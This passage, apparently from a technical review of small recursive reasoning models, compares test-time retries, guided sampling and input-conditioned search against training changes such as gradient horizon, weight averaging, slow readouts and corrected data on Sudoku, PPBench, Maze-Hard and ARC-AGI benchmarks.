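Illouz removed most of that waste with Gated Answer Resampling (GAR). It runs one standard pass and checks q̂. If q̂ is zero or higher, it returns the grid. Otherwise it restarts from the usual state, except that in the answer state y it replaces the vector of every cell the model has to fill in with a random vector of the same length as the usual starting one. After 16 more steps it checks q̂ again, and it repeats this until q̂ reaches zero or the budget runs out. If no attempt reaches zero, GAR returns the grid with the highest q̂.

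On 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, the standard pass failed on 141. The halting score was negative on 140 of these and on none of the solved puzzles, so only failed puzzles were retried. With up to 64 retries, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 99.4%, using 2.03 standard passes per puzzle when averaged over all puzzles. On 308 PPBench validation puzzles, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 85.6% at an average of 7.08 passes. Rejected puzzles took far more compute than these averages, with about 7 retries for a Sudoku and 22 for a PPBench puzzle, and the hardest ones used all 64.

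Illouz ran two depth-only controls on the same weights. The plain version ran every puzzle for more steps. On Sudoku-Extreme, 64 steps gave 92.8% accuracy and used as much compute as 4 standard passes. On PPBench, 48 steps gave 68.2%, slightly below the standard pass, because the model solved 8 new puzzles but lost 10 that it had solved by step 16.

In the stricter version, only the rejected puzzles continued, under the same stopping rule as GAR, so the solved puzzles were protected. With up to 64 extra blocks of 16 steps, this version reached 97.4% on Sudoku-Extreme and 75.0% on PPBench. Selective depth is a much stronger baseline than plain depth, but it still left four times as many Sudoku failures as GAR and used more compute.

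This control also puts an upper limit on how many failures bad basins can explain. Adding 16 blocks of depth alone repaired 74% of the Sudoku failures, so at most 26% were stuck. On PPBench it repaired 16%, so up to 84% may have been stuck. The 74% for Sudoku is consistent with Krishna and colleagues' finding that roughly two-thirds of failures in two of their models were unfinished runs.

### Which state carries the failure

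PTRM adds noise to the reasoning state z, and GAR adds it to the answer state y. To test whether this difference matters, Illouz gave every method the same weights, puzzles and stopping rule, and changed only what happened at each retry. The table shows the share of standard-pass failures that each method repaired after 16 retries.

| Change at each retry | Continue the failed run: Sudoku / PPBench | Restart: Sudoku / PPBench |
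|---|---|---|
| None | 74% / 16% | 0% / 0% |
| Noise in z before every step | 71% / 18% | 78% / 25% |
| Fresh z, once | 74% / 19% | 79% / 21% |
| Fresh y, once | 89% / 34% | 88% / 40% |

When a run continues from its failed state, a fresh z repairs almost no more puzzles than running longer, while a fresh y repairs many more. Illouz attributes this to the order of the updates. A fresh z feeds into one call to the network before the next of the cycle's six updates to z overwrites it, while y feeds into all seven calls. A wrong answer in y therefore pushes z back towards that answer at each of the six updates.

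Illouz tested this by running disturbed and undisturbed copies of the same failed Sudoku runs and measuring how similar their states were in direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. One step after a complete replacement of the reasoning state z, the similarity between the two copies of z was already back to 0.83. One step after a fresh y, with z left alone, it was down to 0.57, so changing y disturbed z more than changing z itself did.

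A fresh z still has some influence, since sixteen steps later the decoded grid had changed about as much as after a fresh y. In restarts, where y holds no wrong answer yet, a fresh z repaired 79% of the Sudoku failures. In continued runs, about half of the gain from a fresh y came from erasing the old answer, and the rest came from the random direction. Once y was fresh, restarting and continuing did about equally well on Sudoku, scoring 99.4% and 99.7% after 64 retries. On PPBench, restarting scored 2.6 points higher.

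In Illouz's headline comparison, GAR scored higher than PTRM on Sudoku-Extreme with the same weights and 197 times less compute. PTRM scored 98.6% with its published setting of 400 standard passes. Most of the difference in compute comes from skipping the puzzles that are already right. When Illouz applied the same rule to PTRM, its compute fell to 8.65 passes, 4.3 times GAR's, with almost the same accuracy. On PPBench, the rule reduced the ratio of PTRM's compute to GAR's from 42 to 6.

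The PPBench scores are not comparable across the two papers either. Illouz's TRM scored 68.8% on its validation puzzles before any retries, while Sghaier and colleagues' scored 81.2% on theirs. GAR's 85.6% is therefore well below PTRM's published 94.6%, even though GAR scores higher when both use the same weights. Illouz also chose GAR's design after seeing results on the same puzzles and used one trained model per benchmark, so GAR's lead could shrink on new data.

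### Guiding attempts while they run

PTRM and GAR evaluate an attempt only after it ends. Corbett, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, instead use the halting head during the run, in a statistical method called a particle filter. They start 16 copies of a puzzle and add noise to both z and y. After each cycle of seven calls, they multiply each copy's weight by the halting head's estimated probability of success, raised to a power β. With β = 0.25, a copy with an estimate of 90% keeps 97% of its weight and one with 1% keeps 32%.

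If a few copies come to hold most of the weight, the filter resamples by duplicating them and dropping those with little weight. It does this when the effective sample size, 1 / (the sum of the squared weights), gets too low. This number is 16 when all copies have equal weight and 1 when a single copy has all of it. The Sudoku filter resampled when this number fell below 30% of 16, and at the end it returned the answer with the highest weight.

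With 16 standard passes per puzzle, the filter raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 85.9% to 98.0%. It raised accuracy on four kinds of PPBench puzzle from 62.5% to 77.9%, using the noise and β settings from Sudoku. But guidance during the run gave no measurable improvement here. Corbett and colleagues got 98.1% and 79.5% by running 16 noisy copies without guidance and picking the one with the highest final q̂, as PTRM does.

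They support watching the whole run with a stress test, in which they added large random errors to every halting score and reselected answers on Sudokus that the standard pass had failed. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 65.3% when they chose by the final score alone, but was still 83.9% when they added up the log-probabilities from all 48 cycles, because the errors partly cancelled. This robustness comes from the summing, which doesn't require duplicating copies, but real halting heads may not fail so randomly.

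### Depth and width at equal compute

The table collects the comparisons in which longer runs and fresh attempts had similar budgets. The numbers in brackets are costs in standard passes.

| Experiment | 16 steps | Longer runs | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sghaier and colleagues, PPBench golden set | 62.6% | 69.4% (100) | 89.8% (100) |
| Sghaier and colleagues, PPBench validation | 81.2% | 83.4% (100) | 94.6% (100) |
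| Sghaier and colleagues, N-Queens, 16×16 board | 48.1% | 68.8% (20) | 75.5% (20) |
| Corbett and colleagues, Sudoku-Extreme | 85.9% | 95.7% (16) | 98.0% (16) |
| Corbett and colleagues, PPBench, four kinds | 62.5% | 63.6% (16) | 77.9% (16) |
| Illouz, Sudoku-Extreme, rejected puzzles only | 85.9% | 97.4% (3.3) | 99.4% (2.0) |
| Illouz, PPBench validation, rejected puzzles only | 68.8% | 75.0% (15.2) | 85.6% (7.1) |

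Fresh attempts do better in every row. Their lead is small on Sudoku, where most failures are unfinished runs, and large on PPBench, where most failures are not. N-Queens, in which the model must complete a board so that no two queens attack each other, is in between. However, Corbett and colleagues measured the 95.7% on a subset of 256 puzzles, where the standard pass scored 86.7%.

The first five rows also give width an advantage, because a halting head picks the best answer from the fresh attempts, while the long run has to return whatever answer it has at the last step. Illouz's rows use the same selection rule for both. On PPBench, that rule made 48 steps gain 2.6 points instead of losing slightly. With up to 64 extra blocks of 16 steps, depth gained 6 points, while the same number of fresh attempts gained 17.

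### Changing the question

Some puzzles remain unsolved after both longer runs and random restarts. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that both methods apply the same update F to the same puzzle x, so the wrong attractors stay where they are. Changing x changes the update and can remove a wrong attractor. Shi and colleagues confirmed this with computer-assisted proofs for small models trained on 4×4 Sudokus.

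Their method, ICS, starts with a normal run. If that fails, it finds the cells where the model's top two choices are closest, writes one of the alternative digits into the puzzle as if it were given, and restarts. It ranks the results by how few of the given and assumed digits they contradict, then by q̂, and adds more assumptions to the best ones. If that also fails, it tries equivalent versions of the puzzle, much like Ren and Liu's relabelling.

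Shi and colleagues compared ICS with 6,400-step runs and with PTRM on the same weights. Without a program to check the answers, ICS scored 99.7% on Sudoku-Extreme, against 98.1% for the 6,400-step runs and 98.3% for PTRM. On tapa, ICS scored 86.7%, the 6,400-step runs 67.7% and PTRM 74.9%. ICS also used at most a tenth as much compute as the methods it beat.

Ordinary Sudoku programs search by assuming a digit and looking for contradictions, so some of this gain comes from the search procedure. For every kind of puzzle, someone also has to specify which cells ICS may fill in and which rewritings are valid.

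### When the halting head is wrong

PTRM, GAR and the particle filter all depend on the halting head to identify correct answers. The head does this almost perfectly on Sudoku but not on Maze-Hard, where the methods' gains mostly disappear.

Sghaier and colleagues ran 100 noisy attempts per maze. In 95.7% of mazes, at least one attempt matched the answer key. Choosing an attempt by q̂, the halting head's score, gave 84.5% accuracy, barely above the standard pass at 83.8% and below majority voting at 87.0%. The answer key accepts only one route per maze, which explains part of the 11.2-point gap between the best possible choice and the halting head's choice. When the researchers accepted any shortest route, the gap shrank to 6.7 points.

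Corbett and colleagues found the same weakness in another TRM. Its halting head gave an average confidence of 99.5% at the end of maze runs, but only 85.6% of those runs were correct. Given a random correct attempt and a random incorrect one, the head scored the correct one higher 89% of the time after the first refinement step but only 68% of the time after the last. On mazes that the standard pass had failed, it did no better than chance. The filter's accuracy was 85.6%, a percentage point below the standard pass, although 91.3% of the mazes had at least one correct attempt.

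They also derived a warning sign that needs no answer key. If p is the share of weight on correct copies, one round of reweighting can change it by at most

|change in p| ≤ (β / 2) × (largest standard deviation of the log-confidence across copies)

On mazes that standard deviation was at most 0.04. The copies' scores were so close that even with β = 1 the filter could move no more than 2% of the weight.

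Longer runs have the same weakness. When Shi and colleagues ran TRM for 6,400 steps on each maze and returned the answer with the highest q̂, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 85.1%. With a perfect checker in place of the halting head, it stayed at 91.6%. The extra steps therefore led to no new solutions, and the halting head picked wrong answers in some runs that had reached the right one. ICS reached 99.1% on the same mazes without a checker, which suggests that different information can make up for a poor halting head.

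Each retry raises the risk further, since it is another chance to accept a wrong grid. On PPBench, at least 15 of the 84 puzzles that GAR retried ended on a wrong grid with a passing score, compared with fewer than 5 of 140 on Sudoku-Extreme. GAR never retried another 12 of the 96 PPBench failures because their halting scores were positive from the start. GAR gained most on sudoku and tapa, but it repaired only about 1 of 12 failures on nurikabe and 1 of 11 on heyawake, both shading puzzles, and raising the number of retries from 16 to 64 didn't help there.

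The head can also be less reliable on slow puzzles than on quick ones. *Speed is Confidence* ran 12 attempts side by side, and accuracy was 99.2% on puzzles where at least one attempt signalled a stop immediately and 78% on those that needed eight steps or more.

Illouz did not test GAR on Maze-Hard or on either ARC-AGI set. The closest available evidence is PTRM's modest result on ARC-AGI-2. With 25 noisy attempts for each altered copy of a task, the share of tasks solved by the top answer rose from 7.4% to 8.5%. The share solved by either of the two answers that the competition allows stayed at 9.7%. The standard procedure already votes over many altered copies of each task, so it makes many parallel attempts before PTRM adds any. Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the halting head is also weaker on problems like these, where a right answer is hard to verify.

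## How much accuracy do training changes add at the same size?

Retraining can raise accuracy much more than longer runs or fresh attempts, which leave the trained weights unchanged. In one TRM experiment, changing how the error signal travels during training raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 56.5% to 87.4%, with the same 5 million parameters and the same computation per answer.

### What separated TRM from HRM

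HRM scored 55.0% on Sudoku-Extreme with 27 million parameters, and TRM scored 87.4% with 5 million. To see which differences mattered, Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one feature of TRM at a time and retrained the model.

| Version of TRM | Accuracy | Parameters | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4% | 5M | – |
| Error travels back through 2 calls, as in HRM, instead of 7 | 56.5% | 5M | training |
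| No averaging of weights | 79.9% | 5M | training |
| HRM's costlier halting loss | 86.1% | 5M | training |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% | 5M | recursion |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% | 5M | recursion |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4% | 10M | architecture |
| Four layers instead of two | 79.5% | 10M | architecture |
| Attention instead of fixed mixing | 74.7% | 7M | architecture |

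With weight averaging, TRM uses a running average of its recent weights at inference. Each training update moves this average a thousandth of the way towards the newest weights. Averaging smooths out swings late in training and adds no computation at inference.

The architectural rows are weaker evidence about fixed-size models because all three versions have more parameters than the full model. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared shared and separate networks with equal parameter counts and found that sharing did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku.

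Six of the changes in the table separate TRM from HRM: a longer gradient path, weight averaging, a halting loss that needs less compute, a shared network, fewer layers and an attention-free design. Their separate effects add up to 65 points, about twice the 32-point difference between the two models, so the effects overlap heavily. TRM with HRM's short gradient path kept the other five changes but scored only 1.5 points more than HRM, so most of the benefit of those five appears only with the longer gradient path.

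Differences of a point or two in this table mean little, since TRM's score varies by several points between training runs. Illouz also notes that the TRM paper specifies the AdamW optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and 60,000 passes over the data, while the released code uses a different optimiser and 50,000 passes. A gap of 31 points is far too large to come from either the variation between runs or these differences in the recipe.

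### How far back the error signal should travel

Every call to the network uses the same weights, so the weights affect the final state through every call. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, write the resulting gradient as a sum with one term per call:

full gradient = Σ (t = 1 … T) J_T · J_(T−1) ⋯ J_(t+1) · P_t

P_t is the direct effect of the weights on the output of call t. Each J is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the output of one call responds to a small change in the state it receives. Truncation keeps only the last B terms. Within one refinement step, TRM has T = 21 and B = 7, and HRM's rule corresponds to B = 2.

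A horizon that is too short drops the terms that would train early calls to produce something useful for later ones. When the horizon is too long, the term for an early call contains a long product of Jacobians. If these matrices mostly shrink a signal, the early terms fade and including them changes little. If they mostly stretch it, the early terms outweigh the recent ones, and small differences between training puzzles cause large, erratic changes to the weights.

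In practice, the error signal can either shrink or grow as it passes backward through a model's loops. Merin (2026) measured it in looped language models in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* In the smallest Parcae model, the signal shrank by about a fifth per loop, and a gradient computed through only the last four of 16 loops missed 42% of the total. In Ouro, the signal grew, and a gradient computed through only two of the four loops missed 81%. The signal can also grow in TRM. Krishna and colleagues found that one refinement step can enlarge a small displacement 27-fold, and the backward pass multiplies by the same matrices.

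Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested the horizon on an arithmetic puzzle. The model is given three to eight digits and a result and must fill in the missing operators, with up to 16,384 possible combinations. Training used results from 0 to 101. They tested the model on new sets of digits with results in that range, and separately on results from 102 to 201, which did not appear in training. Each refinement step has four cycles of three calls, two that update the reasoning state and one that updates the answer. The eight runs differed only in which calls carried gradients.

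| Cycles with gradients | Reasoning updates with gradients, per cycle | Calls with gradients | Results 0–101 | Results 102–201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 97.4% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 98.1% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 99.5% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 99.6% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 96.3% | 71.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 99.3% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 95.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 89.1% | 59.9% |

Almost every run does very well on familiar results, but the run that does best on them, at 99.6%, is close to the worst on unfamiliar ones. The short-horizon models apparently learned regularities of the training range instead of a general procedure. The team reports 17.88% for one run and 71.16% for another, though both send gradients through six calls. The lower figure is that run's best score at any point in training, chosen using the unfamiliar test problems themselves, and its final weights scored 8.8%.

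The paper concludes that an intermediate horizon is best, but the table supports only a weaker version of that claim. Four of the settings end below 24% and the other four above 47%. Within the better group, accuracy goes from 71% to 66%, 48% and 60% as the horizon grows, which looks more like variation between runs than a smooth peak. With one seed per setting, we can't tell how much of it is due to chance. The drop to 89.1% on familiar results with all 12 calls is better evidence that a long path makes training harder, since that model fits even the easy cases worse.

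In *Universal Reasoning Model*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer looped transformer on ARC-AGI-1 with eight loops per refinement step and varied how many of those loops gradients passed through. The model's top answer solved 22.5% of tasks with gradients through one loop, 34.3% with two, 39.5% with five and 36.3% with all eight. They attribute the lower accuracy with all eight to noise and instability that build up in gradients from early loops. Going from one loop to two gained about twelve points, while going from eight to five gained about three, so in this sweep passing gradients through too few loops lowered accuracy far more than passing them through too many.

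The URM paper's main ablation suggests a much larger gain from truncating gradients. The full four-layer model, URM, solved 53.8% of tasks, and the version listed as lacking truncated gradients solved 40.0%. But that version's scores match, to the decimal on all four of the paper's measures, those of a plain looped transformer that also lacks URM's other main addition, a small convolution that mixes neighbouring cells. If both rows describe the same model, truncation accounts for about five of the 14 points and the convolution for the rest.

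A network trained with a long horizon can also learn the wrong thing even when training is stable. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained a small recurrent network to run breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node one hop at a time. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and 99% of the graphs were at most five hops deep. The target at every step was the correct set of reached nodes. The researchers then tested the network on graphs dozens of hops deep. With the full gradient, 6 of 23 training runs failed on the deepest dense graphs, even though all six networks had reproduced every training target perfectly. These networks marked nodes as reached long before the search could have got to them. With the gradient cut after every step, none of the 23 runs failed.

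The failures came from the hidden state, which drifted when nodes had unusually many neighbours. Training with the full gradient rewards storing information in that state for later steps. The information becomes unreliable later in a run, after a number of steps that differed between the six networks, but the training graphs are too shallow to expose this. Cutting the gradient removes the reward, but networks that summed their neighbours' states instead of averaging them still failed in 10 of 23 runs with the gradient cut. Removing the neighbour count from the input fixed the original network under either rule. The evidence for the difference between 6 and 0 failures also weakens after correction for multiple comparisons, with p rising from 0.031 to 0.16.

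Breadth-first search suits a short gradient horizon because training supplies the right intermediate answer at every step. A Sudoku has only the final answer as its target, so the calls inside a refinement step depend on the gradient for their training. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) found that the necessary horizon grows with the distance information has to travel. They built networks whose connections follow the rules of the puzzle. Truncating the gradient did little harm when cells that constrain each other were linked directly, but the networks needed a longer horizon when cells communicated only through intermediate nodes for rows, columns and boxes.

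Their work also includes one of the largest gains at matched size. An older design with similar wiring and about 32,000 parameters, trained with the full gradient, solved 13% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Their version, at the same size and with TRM's training machinery, solved 98.7% in one run per puzzle. That machinery includes a separate answer state and repeated refinement at inference, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better training from that of more refinement.

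Xiong and colleagues found that, for the same training compute, looped language models reach lower prediction error on ordinary text when trained with the full gradient through fewer loops than with a truncated gradient through more loops. Two loops were usually enough for that task, which is very different from solving Sudoku with 672 layers.

### Batches and stabilisers

Developers who cannot fit a large batch of examples into memory often split it into chunks and add up the chunks' gradients before updating the weights. In an ordinary network this gives nearly the same update as processing the whole batch at once. Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested whether this also holds for a recursive model that had to predict the state of Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by a fixed rule, after a given number of turns. Accuracy on unfamiliar cases was 63.16% when the model trained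 on 8,192 examples together and 37.71% when they were split into four chunks of 2,048. Splitting the batch also raised the average size of the gradient from 0.38 to 65.

The team treats this as a fact about optimisation and does not explain it. One possible cause is the internal state that recursive training carries from one refinement step to the next. If the chunks reuse the same slots, four chunks would contain four consecutive steps on the same 2,048 puzzles instead of one step on 8,192 different ones. Whatever the cause, the memory available during training affected accuracy even though the model's size and computation at inference stayed the same.

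They also added four stabilisers one after another and trained each version with three random seeds. A learned gate controls how much of each proposed change to the reasoning state goes through. Gradient clipping caps the size of each update. Dropout switches off random parts of the network, keeping the same parts off at every repetition. The last stabiliser adds a little random noise to the states.

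| Configuration | Game of Life, familiar cases | Game of Life, unfamiliar cases | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.95 ± 3.32 | 63.87 ± 2.90 | 97.29 ± 1.06 |
| + gate | 64.24 ± 2.59 | 65.89 ± 2.77 | 98.41 ± 0.25 |
| + gradient clipping | 62.41 ± 1.56 | 63.87 ± 1.54 | 98.50 ± 0.20 |
| + dropout | 61.82 ± 0.34 | 62.09 ± 0.41 | 98.36 ± 0.25 |
| + noise | 66.08 ± 0.11 | 65.80 ± 0.13 | 98.41 ± 0.21 |

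Average accuracy barely changes. On unfamiliar Game of Life cases, all the changes together added about two points, which is less than the spread between runs of the base version. That spread shrank from about three points to about a tenth of a point. For someone who trains a single model, this reliability may matter more than the average gain, because an unlucky run no longer loses several points. The gate stays active at inference, so it is a small architectural change, while clipping, dropout and noise affect only training.

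The recipe did not make extra steps useful on every problem. On Game of Life, a trained model's single-step accuracy peaked at step 3, 4 or 5 and then stayed flat or fell slightly through step 24, although a question can require as many as 50 turns of the game.

The team's main comparison shows much larger gains than those above. Their final model, with nearly twice TRM's parameters, scored 71.2% on unfamiliar arithmetic against TRM's 36.2%, and 98.4% on Sudoku against 87.4%. The arithmetic score is also the best of the eight horizon runs, selected on the same test problems. For Sudoku, they trained on the full training set, while the 87.4% they list for TRM matches the published score from training on 1,000 puzzles. Evidence about gains at the same size therefore has to come from their single-factor experiments.

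### Why a slow readout curbs memorising

Glass and colleagues set out to simplify TRM, and their model, STRM, was also more accurate. STRM is the same size as TRM and uses the same computation per step. They also retuned TRM's training, which raised its score to 88.3%, slightly above the published result, so their baseline is not weak.

STRM keeps one state, s, and updates it with a running average:

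s ← (1 − a) · s + a · f(s + x)

Here x is the puzzle, f is the network, which also rescales s before reading it, and a is a rate that varies from 1/49 to 1 across the 512 numbers that describe each cell. Where a = 1, the network's latest output replaces the old value completely. Where a = 1/49, each call replaces only about 2% of the value, so after the 21 calls of a full refinement step, these numbers keep 65% of the value they had before the step. The network reads all 512 numbers, but the output and the halting head read only the slower half.

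This matters because TRM trains on only 1,000 distinct Sudokus. If the output can read the network's latest result, the network can lower its loss by recognising a training puzzle and outputting its memorised solution in one call. A slow readout prevents this because one call can barely change the answer. The network has to keep moving the answer towards the same solution over many calls as its state changes, which is easier with a general solving procedure than a memorised one. TRM has a cruder version of this protection because it updates its answer only once every seven calls.

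The ablations are consistent with this explanation. Training accuracy in the table comes from the last part of training, and test accuracy from the final weights, averaged over two runs.

| Version of STRM | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Output reads all numbers, fast and slow | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| One shared rate of 1/7 | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| No averaging at all | 99.3% | 55.0% |

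Without averaging, the model solves nearly every training puzzle but barely half of the new ones. Any kind of averaging recovers most of the lost accuracy, and varied rates add another nine points. The slow readout by itself adds about four points, but that estimate is uncertain because the two runs without it scored 83.4% and 90.5%. Randomly varying the rates during training added half a point.

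These results also give a different explanation for TRM's drop to 71.9% with a single state. Jolicoeur-Martineau thought the model had to store its answer inside its scratch work. Glass and colleagues found that a single-state model memorises, but that it can beat a two-state model if part of its state changes slowly.

With each model's best saved weights, STRM beat TRM on Sudoku-Extreme by 3.8 points, 92.1% to 88.3%. By the end of training the gap was 13.9 points, because TRM's accuracy on new puzzles fell late in training and STRM's did not. On PPBench, STRM led by 8.4 points, 84.7% to 76.3%, and by an average of 7.6 points over the second half of training, though the team trained TRM only once there and the test has only 393 puzzles. The two models tied on Maze-Hard. On the two ARC benchmarks, STRM scored 50.0% and 8.3%, against TRM's published 44.6% and 7.8%. The second difference is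 less than one task out of 120.

Some of the PPBench gains came on puzzles that fresh attempts rarely fixed. Illouz's retries fixed about one in twelve failures on the shading puzzles nurikabe and heyawake. STRM raised accuracy on heyawake from 77.7% to 90.8% and on nurikabe from 80.6% to 88.7%, removing 59% and 42% of TRM's failures. The two teams trained different TRMs on different splits, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some failures come from what the weights have learned and not from an unlucky starting state.

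### Better data for the same network

Changing the training data can affect a model's accuracy as much as changing the loss or the gradient. Each training maze in Maze-Hard comes with eight rotated and mirrored copies, and TRM's code rotates the marked route along with the maze. Glass and colleagues found that this makes the labels inconsistent. When several routes are equally short, the program that made the mazes chooses between them by a fixed rule, and a rotated route usually breaks that rule. TRM scored 84.6% without the copies, 11.7% with the inconsistent ones and 94.5% after the team recomputed every route under the original rule.

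The last gain, ten points, came on a benchmark where longer runs and random restarts had added almost nothing. Part of it may come from learning which of several equally short routes the answer key uses, rather than from getting better at finding short routes. A model trained on consistent copies can learn that convention, and when Sghaier and colleagues accepted any shortest route, their TRM's score rose by seven points.

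Accuracy also depends on the number of distinct training puzzles. The Recursive Stem Model, another small recursive design, has a published accuracy of 97.5% on Sudoku-Extreme after training on 3.8 million distinct puzzles, with extra steps at inference. When Glass and colleagues trained it on the standard 1,000 puzzles, it reached 20.5%. By comparison, Ren and Liu gained only five points by adding easier copies of the training puzzles to HRM's data.

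### Moving an ensemble into training

Fresh attempts help because a trained model may fail from one starting state and succeed from another. In *Speed is Confidence*, Joshua Dillon reports that, of the 2,037 Sudokus a TRM got wrong, it solved 89% in at least one of eight versions with relabelled digits.

Dillon built an ensemble by training three models and running each on four rotated copies of every puzzle. A single run of one model averaged 85.5%. Averaging the 12 sets of output probabilities gave 91.5%, and taking the answer from whichever run signalled a stop first gave 97.2%.

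He then moved the competition into training. Each puzzle gets four reasoning states with different starting values and one shared answer state. At every refinement step:

1. The network updates all four copies and produces four answers.
2. The loss uses only the copy with the lowest error, so only that copy trains the weights.
3. The winner's answer state replaces the others', and each copy keeps its own reasoning state.

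The model scored 96.9% ± 0.6 over several seeds with one set of weights and one run per puzzle at inference, nearly matching the score from three models and 12 runs. Its score also varied about half as much between seeds as the baseline's.

Accuracy depended on which states the copies shared. It was 97.7% when they shared the winner's answer state but kept separate reasoning states, 95.9% when they shared both, and 90.3% when they shared neither. Dillon explains this only with the intuition that the answer should converge while the reasoning explores. In his measurements, no starting state came to dominate, and the four won 31%, 23%, 24% and 22% of puzzles. The weights therefore had to work from any of the four, which may be why one is enough at inference.

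The size of the gain is less certain than the 11-point difference suggests. The four-state model trained for 36,000 updates of 192 puzzles each, while the quick baseline trained for 8,000 updates of 384, so the four-state model had more than twice as many training examples before counting the copies. A baseline trained for 36,000 updates took 90 minutes, compared with six hours for the four-state model, but he lists no accuracy for it. Both models also make 60 calls per refinement step instead of TRM's 21, and he tested them only on Sudoku.

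### The size of the gains

The table lists training changes that keep the parameter count and the computation per answer the same, and the share of the baseline's failures that each one fixed.

| Change | Problem | Accuracy | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through 7 calls instead of 2 (Jolicoeur-Martineau) | Sudoku-Extreme | 56.5% → 87.4% | 71% |
| Weight averaging | Sudoku-Extreme | 79.9% → 87.4% | 37% |
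| Gradient through 5 loops instead of 8 (Gao and colleagues) | ARC-AGI-1 | 36.3% → 39.5% | 5% |
| Gradient through 6 calls instead of 12 (Shakhvalieva and colleagues) | Arithmetic, unfamiliar results | 59.9% → 71.2% | 28% |
| One large batch instead of four chunks | Game of Life, unfamiliar cases | 37.7% → 63.2% | 41% |
| Slow readout and averaged state (Glass and colleagues) | Sudoku-Extreme | 88.3% → 92.1% | 32% |
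| Slow readout and averaged state | PPBench | 76.3% → 84.7% | 35% |
| Consistent rotated copies instead of none | Maze-Hard | 84.6% → 94.5% | 64% |
| Four competing states (*Speed is Confidence*) | Sudoku-Extreme | 85.5% → 96.9% | 79% |

Several of the largest gains came from correcting a problem in the baseline, such as a gradient that reached only two calls or a batch split into chunks. Against a well-tuned baseline, the typical training change fixed about a third of the failures. With unchanged weights, Illouz's retries fixed 96% of failures on Sudoku-Extreme at twice the usual compute per answer, and 54% on PPBench at seven times the usual compute.

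Finding a training change that works also takes more trial and error. Anyone can test a longer run on saved weights in minutes, whereas testing a training idea requires training a new model. Dillon lists eleven changes to training or architecture that lowered accuracy by between half a point and 38 points. The worst pushed the model to take different paths on two versions of a puzzle, and the model did so by learning worse solutions for both. A penalty that encouraged the state to settle cut accuracy to about 65%. TRM also lost accuracy when Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced its loop with a procedure that iterates until the state stops changing. Solved runs settle by themselves, but training that forces a run to settle may stop it before it has found the answer.

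## Does repeated refinement matter more during training or at inference?

Most of the training changes described so far did not change the number of refinement steps. To find out whether refinement matters more during training or at inference, a developer can train a model with as many as 16 steps and then check its answer after one step. If that answer is already good, refinement has helped mainly by producing better weights. If it is poor and improves with each further step, the benefit comes from the extra computation at inference.

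### ARC Prize's tests of HRM

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC benchmarks, published an analysis of HRM in August 2025. Wang and colleagues had reported that the model solved 41% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. It solved 32% of the 100 private tasks that ARC Prize tested it on. The foundation called the nine-point drop larger than usual, but estimated that a model overfitted to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM solved 2%.

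Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the company Ndea, then led experiments to find out which part of HRM produced its score. The experiments used the public tasks, and a task counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

In one experiment, each model had the same maximum number of refinement steps in training as at inference. Going from one step to two, which adds one refinement, raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one step to eight doubled it. Jolicoeur-Martineau puts the one-step model at 19% and the full model at 39%. *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a set of reading notes on the post, gives roughly 20% and 40% for the same chart. Because the number of steps changed in both training and inference, this experiment can't show which change caused the gain.

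To separate the effects of refinement during training and at inference, ARC Prize took a model trained with up to 16 steps and recorded its answers after 1, 4, 8 and 16 steps. After one step, this model beat the one trained with a single step by more than 15 points, although both had the same size and did the same computation per answer. Further steps at inference helped much less, with little apparent gain beyond four. ARC Prize concluded that refinement matters more during training than at inference.

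The team also replaced HRM's two networks, one fast and one slow, with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the training procedure the same. Without any tuning, the transformer matched HRM with one refinement step and stayed within about five points of it with more. Most of the benefit of refinement therefore doesn't depend on HRM's two-speed design.

### What the figures show and which one is missing

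These results fill three of the four cells needed to separate the two routes:

| HRM on ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | Answer after 1 step | Answer after 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 1 step | about 19% | not measured |
| Trained with up to 16 steps | more than 34% | about 39% |

The 19% and 39% are Jolicoeur-Martineau's figures for values that ARC Prize shows in a chart. The 34% is a lower bound, calculated by adding ARC Prize's 15-point gap to the 19%.

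Accuracy rises by about 20 points from the top left cell to the bottom right. Training accounts for more than 15 of those points, measured with one step at inference. The remaining points, fewer than five, combine the gain from running the one-step model for more steps with the interaction between training and inference. The data can't separate these two effects because ARC Prize did not run the one-step model for more steps.

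The interaction between refinement in training and at inference depends on how the model trained with one step would score when run for more steps, a result missing from ARC Prize's figures. If it stayed at 19% however long it ran, its gain from extra inference steps would be zero, and the interaction would be a few points. If it climbed to 35% after 16 steps, the extra steps would have replaced most of the benefit of refinement in training, and the interaction would be at least 11 points negative. The second case seems unlikely, since a model trained with one step has never had to continue from a state it produced itself, but the figures don't rule it out.

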